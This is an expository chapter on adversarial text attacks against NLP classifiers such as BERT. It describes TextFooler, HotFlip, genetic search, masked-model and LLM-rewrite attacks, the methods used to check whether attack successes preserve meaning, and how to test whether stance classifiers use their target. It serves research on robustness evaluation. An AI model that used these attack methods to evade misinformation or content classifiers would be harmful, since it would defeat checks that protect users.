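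The part-of-speech filter in step 5 depends on how accurately the software tags the words. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler turned "A man with headphones is biking" into "A man with headphones is motorcycle", because "biking" can also be a noun. In another sentence it replaced "shows" with "testify", which is also a verb but doesn't fit when a man shows someone the ransom money.

The sentence encoder in step 6 filters out some bad replacements. In a comment on animated faces, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the encoder and with "diction" when it didn't. Removing the encoder also made the attack stronger, lowering BERT's accuracy under attack on film reviews from 11.5% to 6.2%.

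Similarity scores from sentence encoders depend mainly on how many words two texts share. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per news story and found that antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. Even when the replacements were random common words, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80. Attacks often accept any rewrite that scores above a threshold of 0.85 or lower. TextFooler's published pseudocode also compares each new version with the previous one, although the paper's text describes a comparison with the original. If an attack follows the pseudocode, several small changes could each pass the similarity check and still add up to a large one.

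A stricter threshold can make the grammar worse. Different forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", tended to have more similar embeddings than true synonyms, so raising the threshold tends to remove the synonyms first and keep the other forms. A later version of TextFooler added LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 correct sentences and put an average of 4.37 verbs in each into the wrong form, and LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence.

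A constraint that rarely fails can still spoil many results, because the search selects for candidates that change the classifier's prediction, and edits that reverse the meaning are especially likely to do that. If one candidate in 100 reverses the meaning and still passes the constraints, an attack that tries 150 candidates will include one or two such edits on average. The goal function compares the new prediction with the *original* label, so it counts a classifier as fooled even when the classifier has correctly followed the change of meaning. Against a perfect classifier, only these edits would succeed, so they make up a larger share of successful attacks as classifiers improve.

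### What the main variants change

Most other attacks keep the same structure and replace one or two components. The table breaks down five attacks from 2018 to 2020, following TextAttack's documentation.

| Attack | Transformation | Constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, by word importance |
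| HotFlip, word version | Words chosen with gradients | Word similarity, part of speech, number of words changed | Beam search |
| Genetic attack | Neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Word distance, share of words changed, fit with the context | Genetic algorithm |
| BAE | Words from BERT | Sentence similarity | Greedy, by word importance |
| BERT-Attack | Words and parts of words from BERT | Sentence similarity, number of words changed | Greedy, by word importance |

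### Character flips guided by gradients

TextFooler has to query the classifier about each candidate separately, but a white-box attacker can estimate the effects of many candidates at once. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) does this using the *gradient*, the rate at which the classifier's loss (a measure of its error) changes with each number in the input.

HotFlip was made for classifiers that read text character by character. Each position in the text has one number for every character in the alphabet, with 1 for the character that is there and 0 for all others. Replacing character a with character b changes one number from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss J is:

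∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every possible flip. Trying every flip in a 100-character text with a 70-character alphabet would take 6,900 queries. In one news story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%).

HotFlip uses *beam search* to find several flips that work well together, keeping a fixed number of the best partly edited texts at each step instead of only one. The main source of error is that a gradient is exact only for tiny changes, so it can misestimate the effect of swapping a whole character. Recomputing the gradient after every flip limits this error.

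In the word version, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only one or two replacements per text, and each new word had to have the same part of speech as the original and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. They found 41 successful examples, or 2% of the sentences that their sentiment classifier had got right. TextFooler succeeded against most film reviews in 2019, but it accepted a similarity of 0.7 and could change as many words as it needed. The classifiers and data also differed, but TextFooler's looser constraints probably explain much of the gap.

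HotFlip is of little use against a commercial language model that only returns answers, because the attacker can't compute the gradient.

### Genetic search

Deleting one word at a time can hide the importance of a repeated cue. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked a film review that complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". Deleting one "terrible" leaves two others, so the score may barely move. Their genetic algorithm avoids the ranking and improves a whole group of edited texts together:

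1. Make 60 copies of the text and replace one randomly chosen word in each. For each replacement, find up to eight near neighbours, keep the four that best fit the context according to a language model, and choose the one that most raises the score of the wrong label.
2. Score each copy by the probability of the wrong label. If the best copy already gets that label, stop.
3. Otherwise keep the best copy and fill the other 59 places with "children". To make a child, pick two copies, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, and take each word at random from one of the two.
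4. Replace one more word in each child and return to step 2, for up to 20 rounds.

In the review, the attack changed the three uses of "terrible" to "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", and replaced two other words. The prediction went from negative, at 78% confidence, to positive, at 60%. When Alzantot and colleagues applied the same kind of replacement greedily, they succeeded on 52% of reviews, compared with 97% for the genetic algorithm, so the greedy search had missed many edits that work. However, with these settings, the genetic algorithm could need nearly 5,000 queries for one text.

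*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, a genetic attack that looks for replacements that suit the four words on either side. It lowered the accuracy of BERT and two older kinds of classifier further than BAE did. However, it changed more words and has no constraint on part of speech or sentence similarity, so its better search may account for only part of the difference. Its outputs include ungrammatical phrases such as "to describes themselves" and "cascade over per screen". Singh and colleagues also found that all the attacks they tested tended to swap names, such as Melbourne for another Australian city. Such names have similar embeddings because writers use them in similar ways, but swapping them changes the facts.

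### Replacement words from a masked language model

BERT was trained partly to predict hidden words, so it can suggest replacements that fit the surrounding sentence. BAE and BERT-Attack, both from 2020, use BERT this way and otherwise work much like TextFooler. The attacker can hide the original word, or leave it visible and take BERT's other predictions for that position.

The advantage is better grammar. The weakness is that a word can fit a sentence but change its meaning. For example, "The film was ..." can continue with either "wonderful" or "dreadful". In the tests by Singh and colleagues, BAE changed "powerful" to "short" in "the result is a powerful, naturally dramatic piece", and "tears" to "greed" in another review.

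Chiang and Lee found an antonym in roughly one of every 11 to 17 lists of 30 BERT candidates. An attack may go through several lists per text, so it has several chances of drawing an antonym, and the sentence encoder gives antonyms about the same score as synonyms. Counter-fitting doesn't help because BERT's candidates don't come from the counter-fitted embeddings.

### Rewriting whole sentences with a language model

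A large language model can replace the word-by-word transformation. The attacker asks it to rewrite the whole text, which may change the word order and sentence structure, and the goal function checks the classifier's output as before. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, by Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, uses such rephrasings as a starting point and limits the number of queries.

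Asking a language model for variations may not be enough to fool a classifier. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested a 2023 method in which a language model adds typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases. It fooled GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B at most about 1% of the time, which they attribute to the lack of guidance about what to change. Newer classifiers can still be vulnerable to simple edits. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* reports that attacks that searched for vulnerable words and characters were up to 27% more successful on Gemma, a language model from Google, than on BERT.

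*StanceAttack* (Zhao and Caragea, 2026) uses ChatGPT to write adversarial examples for stance classifiers built on pretrained language models. On two benchmark data sets, the attack succeeded more often than traditional ones and needed fewer retries. Human raters found that the new texts kept the original meaning.

Constraints are harder to set for whole-sentence rewrites than for single-word replacements. There is no list of replaced words to check, and a good paraphrase may share few words with the original, so a strict similarity threshold could reject it. Another language model can judge similarity instead, but it also makes errors. Sultana and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B gave high similarity scores to rewrites that kept only fragments of the original text.

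In stance classification, a small omission can change the correct label. Cutting "The policy is harsh but necessary" to "The policy is harsh" keeps most of the words and the tone but removes the support for the policy.

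## Checking that the edited text keeps its label

A search attack sometimes counts an edit as a success when the edit has changed the correct label, so the classifier's new answer is not an error. TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" in one film review to "terribly jointed portrayals", and a BERT classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, as many readers would. In another review, the attack changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and the answer changed from negative to positive.

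Both rewrites were among ten attempts that Morris, Lifland and colleagues picked at random for *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). They wanted to know whether two well-known attacks kept the meaning of the texts they edited, as the attacks' developers had claimed.

### Four constraints on an edit

Morris and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the edit makes the classifier mislabel the text and meets the linguistic constraints the situation requires. They propose four constraints and illustrate each with an edit that violates it, using Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

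| Constraint | Requirement | Edit that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" |
| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Overlap | Most characters stay the same | "conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day" |
| Non-suspicion | Readers don't notice that someone edited the text | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

TextFooler broke the semantics constraint when it changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike" in a film review, and the grammar constraint when it changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick". It also changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", a grammatical phrase that hardly anyone would write.

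Which constraints matter depends on what the attacker wants. A copied essay needs good grammar to get past a plagiarism checker undetected, but a pirated document may not, because the people who download it know that someone has altered it and don't mind.

Editing a text to test a classifier must not change the text's correct label. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the label, but not always. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the label. An edit can also damage the meaning without changing the label, for example by garbling half of a film review that is still obviously negative.

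### How judges rated two attacks

For each attack and data set, Morris and colleagues randomly chose 100 successful rewrites and had ten crowd workers compare each one with its original. The workers rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues had set the pass mark at 4 ("agree"). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues.

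The attacks did not meet the other constraints much better. The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in 50% of TextFooler's rewrites and 32% of the genetic attack's than in the originals. In a separate test, judges guessed whether single sentences from film reviews were real or computer-altered. They called 57% of TextFooler's rewrites computer-altered, but also 19% of the unedited sentences.

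These ratings show that the attacks often damage the meaning, but they do not show how many of the successes are false. An average of 3.28 could mean that nearly all the rewrites were doubtful, or that about half were fine and the rest were bad.

### TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted, with the same search method but thresholds based on human judgments. They asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, and used the answers to set the minimum similarity between the two words' embeddings at 0.9. They then generated rewrites with five thresholds for sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and chose 0.98, where judges on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. They also used LanguageTool to reject any edit that added a grammatical error.

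With the new rewrites, the average rating for meaning rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB (long film reviews), from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp (business reviews) and from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR (single sentences from film reviews). But the attack now failed most of the time. The table gives success rates against BERT, first for both attacks and then for TFAdjusted with one constraint removed.

| Data set | TextFooler (%) | TFAdjusted (%) | No word threshold (%) | No sentence threshold (%) | No grammar check (%) |
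|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 | 22.9 | 5.8 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 28.7 | 11.6 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 | 31.2 | 9.0 |
| MultiNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 | 44.4 | 15.4 |

The word threshold mattered most by far, and the sentence threshold came second. Without the word threshold, success on IMDB was slightly higher than TextFooler's, which is possible because TextFooler still applies a looser one.

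The grammar check made a difference of less than two points. Chiang and Lee found that LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms, which may be one reason. Morris and colleagues report that 0% of TFAdjusted's rewrites added grammatical errors, but they used LanguageTool both to block errors and to count them, so the count excludes any error it misses.

Some of the remaining successes are clear errors by the classifier. In one review, TFAdjusted changed only "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", and BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive.

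### Why an earlier check looked better

TextFooler's developers had also asked people to judge its output, and got much better results. Two judges labelled a shuffled mix of original and edited texts, and both versions got the same label for 92% of 100 film-review sentences and 85% of 100 SNLI pairs. The judges also rated each edited text as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the ratings averaged 0.91 for the film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI.

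Much of the difference in the ratings probably comes from the wording of the question. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two sentences similar when the sentences share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. "The film was good" and "The film was bad" are similar in that sense. Asking whether the *changes* preserve the meaning directs attention to the words that differ.

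The 92% measures something different, because the judges who assigned labels did not have to compare the rewrite with the original. A rewrite can lose much of its meaning and keep its sentiment, so agreement on labels can be high even when the rating for meaning is mediocre. Label agreement is more relevant for testing a classifier, but the evidence for it was thin because it came from two judges, 100 sentences, and rewrites that fooled an older kind of classifier than BERT.

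### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers and recruited 378 people to read the results. Each person first labelled five edited and five unedited texts in random order, without seeing two versions of the same text. Later they compared other edited texts with their originals and rated how well the edits kept the meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

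| Attack | Method | Readers gave the original label (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Words from a masked language model | 55.4 | 1.7 |
| CLARE | Words from a masked language model | 55.4 | 1.7 |
| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5 | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | Words from a masked language model | 71.1 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8 | 2.09 |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2 | 2.67 |
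| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9 | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8 | 2.09 |
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5 | 2.58 |
| Unedited texts | – | 88.8 | – |

Across all nine attacks, readers gave 28.1% of the edited texts a different label from the original. They also disagreed with the official label on 11.2% of the unedited texts, because some reviews are hard to classify and people make mistakes. Only the difference of about 17 points is therefore evidence that the edits changed the label and made the attacks' successes false.

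Readers gave TextFooler's rewrites their original label in 85.9% of judgments, which is not significantly below the figure for unedited texts. However, there were only about 210 judgments per attack, so the study could easily have missed a gap of a few points. Readers gave the same rewrites only 2.47 out of 4 for meaning, which supports the view that both earlier studies were right about different things. The three attacks that take words from a masked language model did much worse on labels, and 55% is close to guessing when there are two labels to choose from.

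Dyrmishi and colleagues chose the texts so that light and heavy edits were equally common. The percentages may therefore differ from those for a random sample of each attack's output. All the texts were English reviews of at most 50 words.

The results for PWWS show how much the standard matters. Chiang and Lee found that only 20.2% of its replacements in news stories were synonyms in the right sense, and they treat the wrong-sense ones as invalid. Yet readers gave the original label to 75% of its edited reviews. The texts came from different tasks, but both results can be true, since a phrase like "I highly urge it" is bad English but still a positive review.

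### AdvGLUE and the figure of 90%

The highest estimate of invalid examples comes from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes AdvGLUE, a benchmark built by attacking classifiers on the tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of English test sets. According to its abstract, around 90% of the examples that attacks generate either change the meaning or mislead human annotators as well. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), among others, repeats the figure.

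The detailed results do not support it. Wang and colleagues filtered the successful attacks in four steps, and only the last two involved people. These are the averages for five word-level attacks on film-review sentences:

| Reason for removal | Share of successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|
| Did not also fool two other models | 61.5 |
| Changed more than 15% of the words | 16.0 |
| Fewer than four of five judges agreed on a label | 8.1 |
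| Judges agreed on a different label | 3.9 |
| Kept | 10.5 |

Most of the removed examples were removed before a judge saw them. An edit that fools one model but not another may still be valid, so the first row doesn't measure whether the edits preserved meaning.

Dividing the number of edited texts the judges rejected by the number they saw gives a better estimate. For film reviews this is 12.0 / 22.5, or 53%, and for the other four tasks it is between 58% and 71%. These shares are still high, but they include disagreement that the edits did not cause. In a trial with unedited texts, the workers who qualified got 89.2% right on film reviews and 80.4% on MultiNLI. If they made mistakes independently, about 9% of unedited reviews and 25% of unedited MultiNLI items would get the correct label from fewer than four of five judges.

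The judges also saw an unusual set of examples. If an edit changes the correct label, every good model should change its prediction to match, which counts as being fooled. Keeping only the edits that fooled three models therefore probably raised the share of invalid ones, while the limit on changed words probably lowered it.

### Correcting a success rate

If people have checked a random sample of an attack's successes, the correction is simple. Let v be the share of the successes that are valid. With N test texts, of which the classifier originally got C right and the attack flipped S:

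corrected success rate = v × S / C

corrected accuracy under attack = (C − v × S) / N

Suppose an attack has a reported success rate of 80%, and judges find that 40% of its successes are valid. The corrected rate is 0.40 × 80%, or 32%. If the classifier originally got 90 of 100 texts right, this correction raises its measured accuracy under attack from 18% to about 61%.

The 32% can understate how often the attack could find a valid edit. Of every 100 texts the classifier got right, the attack found a valid edit for 32 and an invalid one for 48. It stopped searching on those 48 as soon as the classifier's prediction changed. If the search had rejected invalid edits, it would have continued and might have found valid ones. If it had found them for 15 of the 48 texts, the valid success rate would have been 47%, but filtering the old results would still give 32%.

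Tightening the constraints and running the attack again is therefore better than discarding bad examples afterwards. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, for example, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) attacked a RoBERTa classifier for film reviews and had five people judge whether 100 of the successful rewrites were similar in meaning to the originals. They then repeated the attack with a new sentence encoder as its constraint. The usual encoder gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, while the new one gives 0.63.

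| Attack | Reported success (%) | Valid successes (%) | Corrected success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, usual encoder | 96.4 | 43 | 41.5 |
| TextFooler, new encoder | 89.0 | 69 | 61.4 |
| TFAdjusted, new encoder | 12.6 | 94 | 11.8 |

The second attack had a lower reported success rate but found valid edits for many more texts. Someone who only filtered the first attack's results would have estimated the classifier's vulnerability at about 42%, when it was at least 61% by the same standard.

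The last row shows the opposite risk. Nearly all of TFAdjusted's successes were valid, but its thresholds also blocked most of the valid edits that the looser attack found. Morris and colleagues concluded from their low success rates that classifiers are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. Herel and colleagues' results suggest that the thresholds caused much of this apparent robustness. Their judges had an easier standard, though. The question was about "similar meaning" and an average of 2.5 out of 4 was enough to pass, so a stricter question would lower the 61%.

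Controlled edits need a similar correction. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) applied 36 types of edit to texts and checked whether the answers of three prompted language models, including GPT-4, stayed the same or changed as they should. The models failed 18% of the tests on average, but when the researchers examined 937 of the failures by hand, only around 60% were real. If those cases are typical, the true failure rate is closer to 11%. The researchers attribute most of the false alarms to inherent limits of applying this kind of test to language. Having a language model make the edits did not solve the problem.

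### Language models as judges

Human judges are too slow to consult at every step of an attack's search, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. A common method is to check *two-way entailment*, which means that the original and the edited text must each entail the other.

The original and edited texts must entail each other. "The policy is harsh but necessary" entails "The policy is harsh", so a one-way check would accept an edit that removes the support for the policy. The reverse check rejects this edit, because a harsh policy may be unnecessary. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) combines the two-way check with a measure of how much less predictable the edited text is to a language model, because entailment models often tolerate bad grammar.

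Other tests also ask a language model directly about the edit. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes both an entailment check and a language-model judge. For *LBA* (2026), an attack designed to work with few queries, the developers used GPT-4o to check whether rewrites had changed the meaning and asked people to classify the rewrites.

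Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, reworded questions to make language models give answers that a supplied document did not support. They counted a rewording as valid only if another language model judged that the old and new questions entailed each other. The reliability of the resulting success rate therefore depends on how accurately that model judges entailment.

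How much a judge's errors matter depends on how many of the attack's edits are valid. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of valid edits and 20% of invalid ones. If 60 of 100 edits are valid, it accepts 51 valid and 8 invalid edits, so 14% of the accepted edits are invalid. If only 20 are valid, it accepts 17 valid and 16 invalid edits, so nearly half are invalid.

It also matters when the attack uses the judge. For attacks that try thousands of candidates, Sharma and colleagues used a similarity score that takes little compute during the search and applied the judge only at the end, which can miss valid edits in the way described above. In another attack, they used the judge during the search and heavily penalised any rewording it did not rate as equivalent. This avoids missing those edits, but the search then favours edits that both fool the classifier and pass the judge, including ones the judge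 wrongly accepts. An error rate measured on ordinary paraphrases will probably understate the judge's errors in that case. Chiang and Lee recommend testing the checking tools themselves on the kind of strange text that attacks produce.

### A protocol for human checks

A sample of a few hundred texts is enough for a useful correction if it includes unedited texts. Most steps in the following procedure come from these studies.

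1. Draw 200 edited texts at random from the attack's successes. For a controlled edit, draw them from all the edited texts, because an invalid edit can also make an *unchanged* prediction wrong.
2. Draw 200 unedited texts from the same pool. For a search attack, this means texts that the classifier originally got right. Leave out the originals of the 200 edited texts, so that nobody sees two versions of one text.
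3. Give the judges the label definitions that the data set's annotators used. For stance, also give them the target. Test them on 20 unedited items with known labels, and keep those who get at least 85% right, as Wang and colleagues did.
4. Mix the texts and have five people label each one, without telling them which texts are edited. Include "can't tell" as an option, since an edit may leave a text with no clear label.
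5. Only then show the edited texts next to their originals, and ask whether the changes preserve the meaning. Don't ask whether the texts are similar.
6. Calculate the share of judgments that match the assigned label, separately for edited texts (e) and unedited texts (u). Report both.
7. Estimate the share of valid edits and correct the success rate. If many edits are invalid, tighten the constraints, run the attack again and check a new sample.

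With two labels, the estimate for the last step is:

v = (e + u − 1) / (2u − 1)

The formula assumes that every edit either keeps the label or reverses it, and that judges make mistakes equally often on edited and unedited texts. It also treats "can't tell" as a wrong answer, so many such answers would make it unreliable. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' overall figures, e is 0.719 and u is 0.888, so v is about 0.78. About 22% of the edits would then have changed the label, compared with the 28% estimated from the edited texts alone.

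The sample size limits the precision of the result. If 40% of 200 sampled successes are valid, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, and a reported success rate of 80% becomes 32%, give or take 5 points. Correcting for the judges' mistakes widens the margin.

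## Testing whether a classifier uses the target it is given

A stance classifier may receive two inputs, a text and a target, and the edits described so far change only the text. They can't show whether the target has any effect on the answers. To find that out, researchers often start by comparing two setups. A *target-oblivious* classifier is a function of the text alone, and a *target-aware* classifier is a function of both inputs:

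f(text) → stance

f(text, target) → stance

*tWT–WT* (Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly, 2021) gives the example of a tweet about two company mergers: "Aetna-Humana Deal still Probable, Anthem-Cigna Unlikely". Its stance is "support" towards the first merger and "refute" towards the second. A target-oblivious classifier has to give the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong.

If the two setups still get similar scores, the data may not require the target, the target-aware classifier may ignore it, or both may be true for different texts. The data may not require the target because the wording gives the stance away or because each text comes with only one target. The target may also help with some texts and mislead the classifier on as many others. Comparing the predictions text by text can reveal this.

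### Merger tweets with and without a target

WT–WT ("Will-They-Won't-They") is a set of about 51,000 tweets that financial experts labelled for their stance on five mergers. The labels are support, refute, comment and unrelated. For each of four health-care mergers, Kaushal and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models in both setups on the other three and tested them on that one. They also trained models on all four and tested them on the merger of Disney and Fox.

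They then built a second data set, tWT–WT, in which one tweet takes different stances towards different targets, and trained and tested new models on it. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Test merger | WT–WT, no target | WT–WT, with target | tWT–WT, no target | tWT–WT, with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVS–Aetna | 0.673 | 0.668 | 0.161 | 0.460 |
| Cigna–Express Scripts | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.258 | 0.386 |
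| Anthem–Cigna | 0.745 | 0.746 | 0.297 | 0.596 |
| Aetna–Humana | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.340 | 0.598 |
| Average of these four | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.264 | 0.510 |
| Disney–Fox | 0.347 | 0.433 | 0.163 | 0.365 |

On WT–WT, both setups averaged 0.720, close to human experts' 0.736. On five other Twitter data sets, providing the target raised macro-F1 by at most 0.027, and on one about encryption it lowered the score by 0.023.

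A classifier has little need to use the target in WT–WT. Only 2% of the tweets have labels for different targets, and each test covers a single merger, so every tweet in it has the same target. Some words also hint at the label. "Block" appears in 21.8% of the refuting tweets, and "approves" is typical of supporting ones. The target did seem to help with Disney–Fox, perhaps because vocabulary from health-care mergers is less useful there.

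Kaushal and colleagues made tWT–WT from WT–WT in three steps:

1. They added a negated version of each merger as a new target. A tweet that supports a merger refutes its negation, and the other way round.
2. If a tweet had a label for only one merger, and that label was not "unrelated", they paired the tweet with another merger and labelled the new pair "unrelated".
3. To balance the labels, they repeated half of the "comment" pairs and three quarters of the "unrelated" pairs with the negated target, keeping the label.

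The result has 111,596 pairs of a tweet and a target. The labels alone set a limit on how well any target-oblivious classifier can do on such data. For each text, count the pairs that have its most common label, and add up these counts:

maximum accuracy = sum of the counts / number of pairs

After the first two steps, a supporting tweet appears in three pairs, labelled support, refute and unrelated, and a target-oblivious classifier can get only one of them right. Its average of 0.264, not far above the 0.22 of random guessing, is therefore largely due to how the researchers built the data.

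The 0.510 is more informative because it shows that a target-aware classifier can learn to use the target when the training data require it. It doesn't show whether the classifier trained on WT–WT used its target, since that was a different classifier. The two setups on tWT–WT also used different BERT models. The target-oblivious classifier used one pretrained on tweets, but that model was unstable in the target-aware setup, so the researchers used ordinary BERT there. This probably made the gap smaller, because pretraining on tweets tends to help with classifying tweets.

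A classifier can also be given the target and not use it. TAN, an older system designed to pick out the parts of a text relevant to the target, averaged 0.258 on tWT–WT, slightly less than the BERT model without a target. Ghosh and colleagues had found in 2019 that TAN gains nothing from target information.

### Editing the reply or the rumour

Editing the two inputs of one trained classifier in turn is a more direct test than comparing separately trained classifiers. Li and Scarton (2023), in *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?*, did this with the Twitter part of RumourEval 2019, a set of conversations about rumours. Each conversation begins with a *source* tweet that reports a rumour, such as Prince William and Prince Harry donating $100 million to hurricane victims. The source is the target, and the classifier labels each reply as support, deny, query or comment. The training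 rumours come from breaking news such as the Germanwings plane crash, while the test rumours are about natural disasters.

For the first version of the study, from 2023, Li and Scarton fine-tuned BERTweet (a relative of BERT pretrained on tweets), BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet in both setups, five times each. The target-oblivious classifiers read only the reply, and the target-aware ones read the source too. Two further systems, Hierarchical-BERT and Branch-LSTM, read the whole conversation. Li and Scarton removed question marks from the test tweets, then all punctuation. In separate tests, they put "False is not true and", an adaptation of the tautology used for NLI, before the reply or the source.

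They measured performance with F2, a relative of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Their main score is a weighted average that favours the two labels most useful for checking a rumour:

weighted F2 = 0.40 × support + 0.40 × deny + 0.15 × query + 0.05 × comment

The scores for BERTweet were:

| Test set | Setup | Support | Deny | Query | Comment | Weighted F2 |
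|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Target-oblivious | 0.246 | 0.584 | 0.752 | 0.636 | 0.48 |
| Original | Target-aware | 0.222 | 0.515 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.44 |
| No question marks | Target-oblivious | 0.253 | 0.591 | 0.629 | 0.656 | 0.46 |
| No question marks | Target-aware | 0.225 | 0.522 | 0.534 | 0.719 | 0.41 |
| No punctuation | Target-oblivious | 0.226 | 0.573 | 0.632 | 0.710 | 0.45 |
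| No punctuation | Target-aware | 0.212 | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.753 | 0.41 |
| Phrase before the reply | Target-oblivious | 0.034 | 0.365 | 0.517 | 0.106 | 0.24 |
| Phrase before the reply | Target-aware | 0.122 | 0.399 | 0.320 | 0.308 | 0.27 |
| Phrase before the source | Target-aware | 0.176 | 0.518 | 0.666 | 0.618 | 0.41 |

Removing question marks mainly lowered scores on queries. Kaushal and colleagues had found a question mark in more than 75% of the queries in RumourEval 2019 but in only 11% of the other tweets, so a classifier can recognise many queries without knowing the rumour. Branch-LSTM takes the presence of a question mark as an input feature, and its F2 on queries fell from 0.475 to 0.044. Some of these drops may be legitimate, because removing the question mark can change the correct label. "Blood clot?" is a query, but "Blood clot" could be a comment.

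The negation phrase did far more damage. It cost the target-aware BERTweet 37.6% of its weighted F2 when it came before the reply, and 6.1% when it came before the source. The other models followed a similar pattern, apart from Branch-LSTM. The table gives the change in weighted F2 as a percentage of the original score:

| Model | Reply edited, target-oblivious | Reply edited, target-aware | Source edited, target-aware |
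|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | −49 | −38 | −6 |
| BERT | −42 | −29 | +3 |
| RoBERTa | −53 | −43 | −6 |
| XLNet | −24 | −18 | −9 |
| Hierarchical-BERT | – | −36 | 0 |
| Branch-LSTM | – | +47 | +4 |

In both setups, all four models lost a smaller share of their score when they had the source, but telling whether such a difference is reliable requires a paired comparison.

The phrase does not change what the source claims, so a classifier should keep its predictions whether it understands the source perfectly or ignores it completely. The last two columns therefore do not show that the target-aware classifiers rely on the reply and ignore the source. BERTweet's 6.1% loss suggests that the source has some effect. To test whether a classifier uses the meaning of the target, the tester has to change that meaning.

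The reply edit has problems too. Li and Scarton did not test a neutral prefix, such as "True is true and", as a control, so we can't tell whether the negation caused the effect or any odd opening would have done the same. The source edit doesn't fill this gap. It also can't be applied to a target-oblivious classifier, which is not given the source, so the two setups can be compared only on edits to the reply.

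Li and Scarton also report no human check that the edited replies keep their stance. The appendix describes a hand check of the sentiment of 40 tweets, but these were unedited training tweets. Checking stance matters more here than in NLI because "False" is a natural first word for someone denying a rumour, so a reader might well take "False is not true and" as the start of a denial.

The classifiers' predictions shifted towards "deny". When the phrase came before the reply, Hierarchical-BERT's F2 fell from 0.882 to 0.052 on comments and from 0.492 to 0 on queries, but rose from 0.206 to 0.329 on denials, so it must have labelled nearly everything a denial. Branch-LSTM's F2 on denials rose from 0.054 to 0.302. Its weighted F2 rose by 47% because the edit moved some predictions to "deny", a label it had rarely got right and that makes up 40% of the score.

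### Which replies need the target

In the 2024 revision of the study, Li and Scarton dropped these edits and asked people which replies need the target. Two annotators read replies without their source tweets. They guessed the stance of each reply and judged whether they would need the source to infer it. If an annotator's guess differed from the official label, the reply counted as needing the target whatever the annotator had said. The annotators agreed on 72.5% of the replies, which is only moderate agreement after correction for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.565). These are the shares of replies that did not need the target:

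| | Support (%) | Deny (%) | Query (%) | Comment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 29 | 51 | 40 | 0 |
| Test set | 13 | 72 | 30 | 0 |

The target was not needed to identify 72% of the denials in the test set. Many are replies like "Fake news!!", which denies whatever rumour it replies to. This reflects both how people talk on Twitter and the data set itself, so it is legitimate for a classifier to label such replies correctly without the source.

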